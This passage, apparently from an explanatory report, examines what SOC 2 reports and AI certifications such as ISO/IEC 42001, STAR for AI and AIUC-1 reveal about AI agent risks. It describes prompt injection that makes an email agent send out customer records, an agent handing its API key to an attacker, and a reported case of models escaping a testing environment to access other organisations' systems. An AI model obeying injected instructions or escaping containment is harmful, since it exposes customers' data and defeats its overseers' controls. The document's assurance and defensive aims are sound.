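Each criterion states an outcome and leaves the method to the company. CC6.2, for example, requires a company to remove a user's credentials once they no longer have permission to use the system. METR uses a checklist for departing staff, with a three-day limit, and reviews everyone's access each quarter. Another company might use software that removes access within a minute. An accountant could decide that both methods meet the criterion.

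For each criterion, the AICPA also lists points of focus, which are features a good control might have. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls need not address every point, and the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself.

This flexibility lets a nonprofit with 30 staff and a large cloud company use the same criteria. It also means two reports on the same criteria can describe very different levels of protection, so a buyer has to read the controls.

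The current criteria date from 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022, before most companies had AI agents. The AICPA is now revising the criteria. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that comments on the draft are open until 15 January 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a separate proposal to change the rules for management's description. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to be more streamlined and to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Auditors will keep using the current criteria until the AICPA adopts the new ones.

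### One date or a whole period

A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during it. (The AICPA writes "Type 1" and "Type 2".)

For a Type I report, the vendor's auditor might read the access policy and see that the tool refuses to open a transcript without an approved request. If managers later start approving requests without reading them, or an engineer finds a way around the tool, the Type I report would stay the same. For a Type II report, the auditor would also examine requests from across the period and check who approved them.

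Type II reports cover periods of different lengths, which a buyer can't infer from the label. TrueWatch's report covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026. Lamatic.ai's covers 106 days, from 1 April to 15 July 2026, although the company describes its examinations as annual. If a company has one examination a year and each covers 106 days, about eight and a half months of every year fall outside any report.

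### A published report on a platform for agents

Vendors usually show a SOC 2 report only to customers and serious buyers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, as TrueWatch does. But METR has put its *System and Organization Controls Report* online. It is a Type I report on the platform METR uses to evaluate AI agents. Insight Assurance, a Florida accounting firm, signed it on 16 December 2025, but the opinion applies to 1 August 2025.

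The auditor's part takes up three of the report's 40 pages. METR specified the controls and wrote the description of the platform, including the phrase "full audit logging". In the auditor's opinion, the description meets the AICPA's criteria "in all material respects", which is weaker than a guarantee that each phrase is accurate.

The system boundary determines what the opinion covers. The system includes the servers that run evaluations, the stores for logs and results, the proxy through which METR's staff and agents reach the models, a web viewer, and the tools for managing secrets and raising alerts. It excludes developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts, and anything that supports the service only indirectly.

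The report covers only the security category, so it gives no opinion on processing integrity, such as whether the platform calculates an agent's score correctly. Many readers of METR's evaluations would care more about correct scoring than about its staff's access rights.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the platform, and the report carves it out, meaning that the auditor did not examine AWS's controls and assumed that they work. METR assumes that AWS guards its data centres and destroys old hardware properly. For the criterion on physical access, METR lists no control of its own and assigns the whole responsibility to AWS. METR says it reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, so a customer's assurance about the data centres depends on a different auditor's work. The AICPA also allows an inclusive method, in which the auditor examines the supplier's controls too, but a supplier as large as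 AWS has little reason to open its data centres to every customer's auditor.

Because this is a Type I report, the opinion has a further condition. The controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but the auditor gives no opinion on whether they did.

Every SOC 2 Type II report includes a warning about inherent limitations, which is that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. The report therefore can't be used to predict that a vendor will be secure next year, though people commonly use it that way.

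The auditor also restricts who may use the report. The intended readers are METR's management, current and prospective platform users and business partners, accountants who serve them, and regulators. They are all expected to know enough to understand the report's limits. Members of the public can download the report but are not among its intended readers. The AICPA has a shorter report for the general public, SOC 3, which leaves out the detailed controls.

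### The controls for spotting anomalies

The criterion closest to the subject of anomaly detection is CC7.2. It calls for monitoring for "anomalies that are indicative of malicious acts, natural disasters, and errors", and for analysis of whether they are security events. METR lists six controls for it:

| Control for CC7.2 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Watches the network continuously for possible breaches |
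| Log management | Picks out events that may affect security |
| Infrastructure monitoring | Raises an alert when a measurement passes a set threshold |
| Formal policies | State the rules for monitoring and for handling vulnerabilities |
| Patching | Fixes known weaknesses in the servers |
| Vulnerability scans | Search continuously for weaknesses |

Only the top three controls could detect an anomaly as it happens. The policies set out what staff should do, while patching and scanning make an attack less likely to succeed. METR also lists the same scans under seven other criteria, so counting the controls in a report would exaggerate how many separate protections a company has.

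The report also doesn't give the monitoring system's detection rate, false-positive rate or alert thresholds. A company could meet CC7.2 with a detector that misses most attacks if the auditor accepted the design as suitable.

A Type II report would also describe each test the auditor carried out and its result. For the threshold alerts, the auditor might sample alerts from the period and check whether staff looked into each one. METR appears not to have published a Type II report since. In a 31 August 2026 post about two security incidents, METR (2026) still cited only the Type I report.

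One of those incidents shows how much the boundary matters. In March 2026 a METR researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that silently switched off its own login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential for accessing a model provider, and the agent gave it up. Over three weeks, the attacker used it to spend model credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing and produce strange errors, and because the credits were free.

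The server was probably outside the boundary, so a Type II examination of the platform might not have covered it. Afterwards METR added alerts on spending where it could, set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys and tightened its rules on personal servers. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive data.

### Testing a control over a period

An auditor can test a control by asking staff about it, watching them use it, inspecting records, or repeating the control to see whether the result is the same. Asking alone is weak evidence, because staff may describe the policy instead of what they do.

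Suppose the vendor's engineers asked to open customers' transcripts 2,000 times during the period, and that 5% of the time, or 100 times, they got access without a manager's approval. The auditor inspects a random sample of 25 requests. The chance that all 25 have a proper approval is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. In general, if a control fails in a share *p* of cases, and the sample is small compared with the total:

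chance that a sample of *n* shows no failure = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| How often the control fails | No failure in a sample of 25 | No failure in a sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

These sample sizes are illustrative. The professional standards leave sample size to the auditor's judgement, and a careful auditor would take a larger sample where a failure would do more harm. Either sample in the table would usually catch a control that fails one time in ten, but would more often than not miss one that fails one time in a hundred.

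Clustered failures are also easy to miss. If an update broke the approval check for one week in a year, and requests were spread evenly, a random sample of 25 requests would include none from that week about 62% of the time.

Some controls happen too rarely to sample. METR reviews access rights every quarter and tests its incident response plan at least once a year. In a 106-day period like Lamatic.ai's, an auditor would find one or two quarterly reviews and perhaps no annual test. If a software control applies the same rule to every request, one or two tests can show that it works, provided the auditor also checks that nobody changed the program during the period.

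The auditor draws the sample from a list that the vendor usually supplies. An access missing from the list cannot be in the sample, however large the sample is. As with the email log, checking that the list is complete requires a separately kept record, such as the storage system's list of opened transcripts.

### Exceptions and the four opinions

An exception is a case where a control did not work as described. If the auditor finds that two of the 25 requests had no approval, the auditor would ask what happened, perhaps test more requests, and look for another control that could make up for the failure. If a manager reviews all opened transcripts every month and had already caught both cases, the auditor might decide that the vendor still met the criterion.

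The opinion would then be favourable, and the two exceptions would appear only in the detailed test results near the back of the report, often with a reply from management. A buyer who reads only the opinion would miss them. There are four possible opinions:

| Opinion | Meaning in a Type II report |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The description is fair, and the controls were suitably designed and worked, in all material respects |
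| Qualified | The same, except for a problem that the auditor names |
| Adverse | The problems are so serious and widespread that the description is misleading or the controls as a whole did not do their job |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion |

Even an unqualified opinion gives only reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. A few exceptions in the test results are not necessarily a bad sign, since they show that the auditor tested thoroughly enough to find them.

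### Who chooses and checks the auditor

The company under examination chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known to be difficult may lose clients to a more lenient one. The company also chooses the system boundary, the categories and, for a Type II report, the period. Companies also pay for audits of their financial statements, and similar safeguards protect both kinds of audit from this conflict of interest. Only licensed accountants can give the opinion, they must be independent of the client, and they risk their licences if they sign something they have not checked.

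Other accountants check the auditors' work through peer review. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have a review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewer looks at a selection of the firm's engagements and decides whether the firm followed professional standards.

This system was poorly suited to firms that produce many SOC 2 reports. Many companies now use compliance platforms, which connect to their systems, collect evidence and prepare documents for the auditor. The AICPA worries that some auditors rely on these platforms so heavily that their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for every client. Someone who reads only one of these reports might notice nothing wrong, because the repetition is visible only across several reports.

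Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the changes the AICPA made in 2026. In May it told reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, or there are other warning signs, reviewers should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They can classify the work as "nonconforming", which may lead to an outside review of the firm's completed engagements. From June the AICPA's staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews in advance. Specialists also re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions.

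A report's reliability depends on whether the auditor chose the tests with the client's risks in mind and looked at the evidence. Using a compliance platform, such as Vanta, which is on METR's list of software, doesn't make a report unreliable. A platform that reads the vendor's records directly could check all 2,000 transcript requests, which removes the sampling problem and is better evidence than 25 screenshots. Reused wording doesn't prove carelessness either. METR's report says that the examination covered controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", a single day, which looks like a leftover from a template for Type II reports.

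It is harder to defend auditors owning shares in compliance platforms. Jake Nix of RISCPoint, a compliance consultancy, argues that an accountant who signs a report must not have a financial interest in the tool that designed the client's controls. He says a growing number of audit firms hold shares in such platforms. In RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), he compares them to the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while earning consulting fees from the company. RISCPoint competes for compliance work, and its press release gives no count of the firms involved. But the objection doesn't depend on the count, because an auditor with shares in a platform gains when companies trust the platform's controls.

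### The allegations against Delve

The best-known dispute over automated reports concerns Delve, a start-up that promised to get companies through SOC 2 in days. On 19 March 2026, anonymous critics writing as DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent clients to "certification mills" that signed without checking. The American Bazaar quotes their claim that Delve faked evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. The critics say they came together after Delve's service disappointed them.

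They relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, with the same typing error in each, but WeMoral is a weak source and treats the allegations as established. Blake Oliver, an accounting commentator, had not verified the allegations when he wrote *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, but found them specific enough to take seriously.

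Delve denied the allegations on 22 March through its co-founder, Karun Kaushik. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said in a later post, "We have never signed an audit report", and added that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. That is how responsibility is supposed to work, but it leaves open whether Delve wrote the conclusions that others signed.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. WeMoral also mentions a class action, which other reports don't confirm. There is no public sign that a regulator has acted against Delve, so the allegations remain unproven. The AICPA's measures do not name Delve, and the AICPA's concern about quick reports predates the scandal. In February, the Journal of Accountancy had already published an article on promises of "fast and easy"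 SOC work.

A buyer who is promised SOC 2 "in days" should ask which type of report the seller means. A Type I report could be quick if the controls already exist. A Type II report needs months of evidence, and software can't shorten the period it covers.

If the allegations are true, Delve's clients may have been deceived about their own security, and those clients' customers also relied on the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may face legal liability. The law firm Jackson Lewis makes a similar point in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*. The firm suspects such practices are not the norm but says there is no way to tell how common they are. It advises buyers to ask what is in scope, when the testing took place, what has changed since and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest.

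Jackson Lewis also advises suspicion when dozens of organisations all report no incidents. A large set of reports with no exceptions is suspicious for the same reason. If 100 vendors each had one control that failed 5% of the time, and their auditor tested 25 cases of each control, about 72 reports should list at least one exception. A buyer rarely sees more than a few reports from the same auditor, but peer reviewers can ask for more.

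## What a SOC 2 Type II report says about agent risks

Suppose the vendor of the email agents has a clean Type II report, which here means an unqualified opinion with no exceptions in the test results. The report covers 12 months, and its system boundary includes the servers that run the agents.

### What a clean report supports

A buyer can conclude that the vendor did its routine security work throughout the year, at least in the cases the auditor tested. Managers reviewed who could open customers' transcripts, and someone approved software changes before release. When an alert came in, staff followed the incident procedure. The vendor also checked its suppliers.

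This is useful evidence about an agent vendor because many agent incidents involve ordinary security failures. Both the Hugging Face attack and the theft of METR's model credits involved misused credentials. A vendor that removes unused credentials leaves fewer for an attacker or a misbehaving agent to find. An access review may also reveal that an agent has been working under an employee's account.

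The report is much weaker evidence about what an agent does with access it is supposed to have.

### Six cases

The table gives the closest criterion for each case. Several criteria overlap, so an auditor might reasonably choose a different one.

| Case | Nearest criterion | What an auditor would examine | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected email makes the agent send out customer records, using its own valid credentials | CC6.7: only authorised users and processes may move data | How the vendor restricts and encrypts outgoing data | How often an injection would succeed |
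| The agent deletes data it had permission to delete | CC6.3: access suited to each role | Who approved the agent's permissions, and when someone last reviewed them | Whether the agent deletes the right data |
| The vendor changes the model mid-period | CC8.1: testing and approval of changes | A sample of changes, with their tests and approvals | Whether the agent now behaves differently |
| Prompts go to a carved-out model provider | CC9.2: risks from suppliers | The vendor's review of the provider | Whether the provider's controls work |
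| The agent feature launched after the period ended | CC8.1, but only for earlier launches | Nothing about this feature | Whether any control covers the feature |
| Logs record logins but not tool arguments | CC7.2: monitoring for anomalies | Whether logging was on and staff followed up alerts | What the agent did after it logged in |

With the injected email, every access check gives the correct result. The agent reads customer records and sends email using a valid credential that permits both. It does so on an outsider's instruction, but access controls don't check where an instruction came from. A list of permitted recipients might stop the outgoing email, but CC6.7 doesn't require one.

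The deletion is similar, but the vendor may be able to reverse it. Suppose E-17 asks the agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes the only record for C-44. If the report includes the availability category, the auditor will have looked at backups and recovery tests, so a buyer can learn whether the vendor has restored data successfully. With nightly backups, the vendor could still lose up to a day of changes. A report on security alone covers recovery from security incidents, and the vendor may not count an authorised deletion as one.

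A random sample can easily miss a change of model. If the vendor made 400 changes during the year and two of them replaced the model, a random sample of 25 would include neither about 88% of the time. A careful auditor would pick those two deliberately if the vendor had recorded them as changes. On stateofai.pages.dev, the consultant Brandon Sneider lists nine gaps that he says auditors are flagging in examinations of AI vendors in 2026. The first is model releases that bypass change management. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this is. The provider may also update a model without changing its name, and the vendor might then have no record of the change.

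If the new model arrived in the tenth month of the audit period, most of the auditor's evidence about the agent would be about a version that customers no longer use.

When a vendor carves out a supplier, the vendor's report has to describe the types of controls it assumes the supplier has. The report may not do even this for a model provider. METR's report, for example, carves out only Amazon Web Services and lists OpenAI among its software, with the purpose "AI tool". That may be adequate for a platform that mainly sends test tasks to models, but an email agent sends customers' messages and account details to the model provider. The buyer of such an agent would need the provider's own SOC 2 report, which may cover different dates and carve out the provider's own suppliers.

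Vendors often supply a "bridge letter", in which management states whether anything important has changed since the report period ended. No auditor examines the letter. If the period ended in June and the vendor launched its agent in September, the letter should mention the launch. If management instead reports no significant change, the buyer should ask why.

A log of logins may well satisfy an auditor under CC7.2, because it can help staff notice a stolen password and the criterion doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. But the log wouldn't record the recipient or text of any email the agent sent. If someone complained about an email, an investigator could establish from the log only that the agent's account was active at the time.

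### Why SOC 2 may say little about agents

One argument is that SOC 2 provides little information about an agent's behaviour because the criteria list no AI risks, management chooses the controls, and the auditor's opinion concerns controls rather than outputs.

According to Sneider, none of the SOC 2 criteria now in force explicitly address AI. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, has published more specific guidance on AI in payment environments. Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) reports its advice to avoid giving one AI system all three of access to sensitive data, communication with outsiders and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. The email agent has all three. This guidance would give an auditor a reason to ask about the combination, which an auditor following the SOC 2 criteria would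 have to think of independently.

However, the PCI guidance is only advisory, and the lack of AI terms in the SOC 2 criteria doesn't necessarily prevent auditors from examining a vendor's controls over AI agents. The criteria don't mention SQL injection either, yet auditors can examine how a vendor protects its databases.

A more serious problem is that management chooses the controls. According to its report, METR also had to identify the risks that threaten its commitments to users. A vendor that has not thought of prompt injection, or would prefer not to discuss it, may list no control against it. Zeltser argues in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that companies have an incentive to favour controls that will produce good evidence.

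Zeltser compares SOC 2 with SAS 70, a 1992 AICPA standard for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Buyers came to treat SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although the provider chose which controls to include and the auditor evaluated only those. SOC 2 is stricter because the vendor's controls must meet set criteria. An auditor who understands agents could object that access reviews alone don't protect customer records from an agent that reads email from strangers.

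What readers can learn about agent risks from a SOC 2 Type II report depends on the auditor's expertise. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the examination team's competence among the matters to consider when a company uses AI.

The premise about outputs is the hardest to rebut because it would hold even if the vendor and its auditor did everything well. For example, one of the vendor's controls might be to test the agent each month with 500 emails containing injected instructions. The auditor could confirm that all 12 tests took place and that someone read the results. Even if the agent followed the injected instructions in 100 of the emails every month, the control would have worked as described, unless its description set a limit on failures.

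Some accounting firms accept this premise. Linford & Co, which Sneider quotes, says auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* also says that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not built to validate an AI system's accuracy. Sensiba offers a separate report for that purpose, so it has a commercial reason to point out the gap.

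### The accounting firms' reply

Other firms reply that SOC 2 can accommodate AI as it stands. Baker Tilly argues that because the criteria state only outcomes, a vendor can include controls designed for AI. It suggests testing models for accuracy, bias and error rates before release, recording every update and retraining, and logging how models behave in use. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) similarly argues that an examination turns technical matters such as automated decision-making into documents that customers can evaluate consistently. Both firms want to sell SOC 2 work, but they are right that the criteria allow such controls.

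For a buyer, the reply succeeds only if the vendor has included such a control and the auditor's test of it reveals something about the agent. The three controls below could all appear in a report on the email agent:

| Control | What a successful test would tell a buyer |
|---|---|
| Staff monitor the agent for unusual behaviour | Someone followed up the alerts in the sample |
| No model version goes live if more than 5 of 500 test injections succeed | The versions in the sample passed that test |
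| The harness holds any email to a recipient outside the original request until a person approves it | In the cases tested, the agent could not write to a stranger without approval |

Monitoring for unusual behaviour is the least informative control, because the auditor doesn't measure the detection rate. The release test gives the buyer a number, but its usefulness depends on which attacks the vendor chose, and attackers who adapt succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest.

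Holding the email is the most informative control because ordinary software enforces it. The auditor can try to have the agent send an email to an unlisted address and see whether the harness holds it. The result doesn't depend on why the model wrote the email, so it applies even to injections nobody has thought of yet. The reply therefore works well for fixed limits on an agent's actions but badly for the agent's judgement, such as whether it should have promised C-44 a refund.

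Many of Baker Tilly's suggestions also belong to the processing integrity category, which vendors can leave out of a SOC 2 report. Sneider says most AI vendors omit it. His April 2026 summary lists processing integrity for Microsoft Azure and Salesforce but not for OpenAI or Anthropic. A buyer may therefore receive a report that doesn't cover the controls the accounting firms suggest.

Even when a report includes processing integrity, the standard depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised only to deliver the agent's emails completely and on time, it keeps that promise by delivering an email exactly as written and on time, even if the agent wrongly wrote that an order had shipped.

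### The AICPA's position on AI

By early December 2026, the AICPA had proposed AI additions to the SOC 2 criteria but had not adopted them. Before the proposal, Baker Tilly described the AICPA's guidance on AI as nonauthoritative, which means auditors don't have to follow it. NYSSCPA's *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025) summarises a report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart on how accountants could provide assurance over AI systems.

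The draft criteria that the AICPA released in October 2026 are much more specific. As Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports, their new points of focus cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- management of training data
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
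- risks from automated decisions

If the AICPA approves the draft, its criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. Buyers will probably receive reports on the current criteria for most of 2027, so they should check which edition the auditor used.

The draft would largely answer the objection that SOC 2 names no AI risks. "Prompt manipulation" presumably includes prompt injection, so an auditor would have a reason to ask about it. But points of focus are optional, so unless the AICPA changes this, a vendor could still satisfy a criterion without any control against prompt manipulation. The auditor's opinion would also still cover the vendor's controls rather than the agent's outputs.

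*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the review as SOC 2 combined with AIUC's own standard. The combination suggests that the AICPA doesn't consider SOC 2 sufficient for agents by itself, though it may also want its members to have a share of a new market. In December, the AICPA appointed Amy Pawlicki, the vice-president who had spoken for the draft criteria, to coordinate its work on AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*).

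### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type II reports. Sneider summarised their scope from the companies' trust pages in April 2026:

| Company | Products | Period | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Team | 1 January to 30 June 2025 | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy |
| Anthropic | Claude APIs, web applications, audit logging, zero-retention services | The previous 12 months | Security, availability, confidentiality |

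This is a secondhand summary of pages the companies wrote themselves, and Sneider advises buyers to ask for the full reports. He also says consumer plans are generally out of scope. If E-17 pastes C-44's letter into a personal ChatGPT account, the report on ChatGPT Enterprise provides no assurance about what happens to the letter. The period covered by OpenAI's report had ended more than nine months before Sneider checked, although OpenAI may have issued a newer report since.

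These reports very probably didn't cover the environments where the 2026 incidents happened. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were running a benchmark, mostly on an unreleased research model. Neither the benchmark nor the model was part of a listed product, and the listed period ended more than a year before the attack. According to CFO Dive, Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's list of products doesn't include a testing environment.

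Only the description in each report, not a list of products, can settle the exact boundary. Research and customer systems may share tools for staff logins or security alerts, and those tools could be in scope. An auditor testing how OpenAI handles incidents would want to know, for example, why staff let the benchmark run continue after the June alert. But if the alert came from a system outside the boundary, it might never be on the list the auditor samples from.

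Leaving research systems out is defensible, since most customers want to know how a company protects the data they send to its products. The incidents don't show that those protections failed. But a clean report on the API isn't evidence that a laboratory can contain its most capable agents during training and testing.

### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can answer many of these questions from the full report. The vendor may have to answer the others separately.

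- **Does the report cover the product and the dates?** The system description should include the agent feature that the buyer will use. If the feature launched partway through the period, the auditor may have little evidence about it.
- **Which categories did management choose?** If the agent's work has to be accurate, a report without processing integrity omits the most relevant category.
- **What exceptions did the auditor find?** The buyer should read management's replies and ask whether the same control has failed since.
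- **Which risks and controls concern the agent?** If neither the report nor the vendor's own risk assessment mentions prompt injection, the auditor probably didn't test any defence against it.
- **Who can change the model?** The vendor should be able to name the versions it used during the period and produce the test results for each one.
- **Where do the prompts go?** The buyer needs to know whether the report carves out the model provider or only lists it as software. In either case, the buyer should ask for the provider's own report.
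- **What does the report expect of customers?** SOC 2 reports often assume that customers operate some controls themselves, such as telling the vendor when an employee leaves. The vendor's controls may not be enough if the customer neglects these.
- **What can the agent do without approval?** The PCI guidance recommends that companies specify which actions need a person's approval and enforce access limits through controls independent of the AI. A buyer can ask for both even if the agent never handles card data.
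- **What do the logs contain?** They should record tool arguments, recipients and approvals, and the buyer should be able to get them after an incident. Passwords and card numbers should not be in them.
- **Who was the auditor?** The buyer can ask whether the firm has examined other agents and whether it has a financial interest in the vendor's compliance platform.

A buyer with little time should first check which product and dates the report covers, because a report on the wrong product makes most of the other answers irrelevant. For an important purchase, the buyer could also ask the vendor to pick a past email from a test account and trace it from request to delivery using only the vendor's logs. This might take an hour, and it would show whether the vendor could investigate a complaint about the agent, which a clean opinion doesn't establish.

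## Other certifications and audits for AI systems

The vendor of the email agents can also pay for an assessment designed for AI. How much this helps a buyer depends on what the assessor examined. For ISO/IEC 42001, assessors look at how a company manages its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI and HITRUST's AI certification are based on lists of controls. For AIUC-1, testers also attack the agent. From 2028, Illinois will require separate audits of the safety practices of companies that develop the most capable models. As with SOC 2, the assessed company usually chooses and pays the assessor.

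### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It applies to organisations that only use AI as well as those that develop it. Unlike SOC 2, it leads to certification.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system. They then assess how well it works in practice, including how the company handles AI risks. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks in between.

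National accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier is competent to audit against ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British certifier is accredited for the standard by the American, British and Dutch bodies. None of these bodies wrote the standard or sells the certificates, so the duties are better separated than in some newer schemes.

An annex to the standard includes a control on event logs. The company decides which stages of an AI system's life to log, but has to log at least the period when it is in use. The company also has a lot of freedom over what to record, so the email agent's log could probably satisfy an auditor without an approval field.

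The auditors don't have to test the agent by attacking it, so a company could follow a thorough procedure for assessing prompt injection every quarter and still sell an agent that often obeys injected instructions. The certificate is better evidence that someone at the company is responsible for prompt injection than that the agent resists it. Companies usually publish the certificate but not the auditors' findings.

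### Checking lists of controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of security and governance controls for AI services. STAR for AI is the programme through which companies show how they meet them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels:

- At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers, with no outside audit. Software can also validate the answers, which earns the company an extra badge.
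- At Level 2, an independent assessor is involved. The assessment extends a SOC 2 examination, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security.

Level 1 validation applies to the questionnaire, so a vendor could earn the extra badge without anyone outside the company examining its agent.

Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced STAR for AI Level 2 in November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach it. Level 2 has since changed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire among the original requirements. Two companies at Level 2 may now have had different assessments, so a buyer should check which one each company had.

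The matrix encourages testing a system by attacking it, but its wording lets companies avoid doing so. According to Cloud Security Alliance, the guidance for model providers calls for adversarial testing "where applicable". For companies that build applications, auditors should look for records of red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) or penetration testing by independent specialists, and for an independent audit at least every 12 months. An auditor following this wording could accept an ordinary penetration test of the email agent's servers, even if nobody sent the agent a letter containing injected instructions.

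STAR for AI's main advantage is its public registry, where a buyer can read a vendor's answers without signing a non-disclosure agreement and compare them with competitors' answers. Level 1 answers are only the vendor's claims, but a specific public claim is easier to challenge than a general promise of security.

HITRUST issues security certifications that are common in American healthcare. The August 2025 edition of its AI specification includes requirements to log and monitor an AI system's inputs and outputs. These are more specific than the SOC 2 criterion on monitoring, which a log of logins might satisfy. A log of inputs and outputs should contain the injected letter and the email that followed, though it might not show whether E-09 approved the email.

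HITRUST also requires least privilege for generative models, which means giving a model only the access its job needs. If the vendor applied this to the email agent, an injection could reach fewer records. Another requirement is a review of the model card, the developer's description of the model. Both are sensible precautions, but a buyer would still need to ask how many attacks the vendor's monitoring catches and who measured that.

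### Attacking the agent

AIUC-1, the standard that the AICPA has combined with SOC 2, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The 15 July 2026 edition of the standard has 51 active requirements. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces them for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries.

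Outside testers have to attack the system with prompt injections and other hostile inputs at least once a quarter. They also have to test its tool calls every quarter, including by trying to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. For the email agent, a tester might put a letter containing a prompt injection in C-44's record and see whether the agent sends out another customer's details.

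AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would show which payment tools the agent can use, the limits on each transaction and the records of past tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. But an agent that promises C-44 a refund by email needs no payment tool, so these tests might not detect the problem. A separate requirement has outside testers check for such promises every quarter if the vendor has listed them among its risks. If it hasn't, testers might never check for them, which is the same weakness that SOC 2 has when management overlooks a risk.

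The standard also covers detection and logging. It divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays":

| Subject | Should | May |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Raise alerts, record suspected attacks, review detection rules every quarter | Check the input filter's false positives and missed attacks |
| Tool calls | Restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate of use, track all calls | Require a person's approval for sensitive actions |
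| Logs | Record inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Record tool parameters, results and approvals; make the log tamper-evident |

The approval field is therefore optional here too. In its advice to the FSB, AIUC is stricter and recommends that financial institutions record tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used and any human approvals, at least for relevant uses of AI. It also advises them not to rely on a model's chain of thought. This advice is sound, and a buyer could reasonably ask a vendor with AIUC-1 to follow it.

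Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs adversarial tests on the agent, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an auditor, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman, another auditor, says the process typically takes four to eight weeks.

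How much this proves depends on how varied the prompts are. If 3,000 unrelated attacks all failed, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would very probably be below 0.1%. But if the 3,000 were rewordings of 30 techniques, and rewording a technique didn't change whether it worked, the evidence would be closer to that from 30 attacks, and the true rate could be nearly 10%. A buyer should ask how many distinct techniques the testers used and whether they adapted them to the agent.

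An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the certified company receives the audit report and test results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that companies in the STAR Registry have been able to display an AIUC-1 trustmark there since July 2026. The trustmark shows that a company passed, but a buyer who wants to know how many attacks succeeded has to ask for the test results.

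### Who benefits when an agent passes

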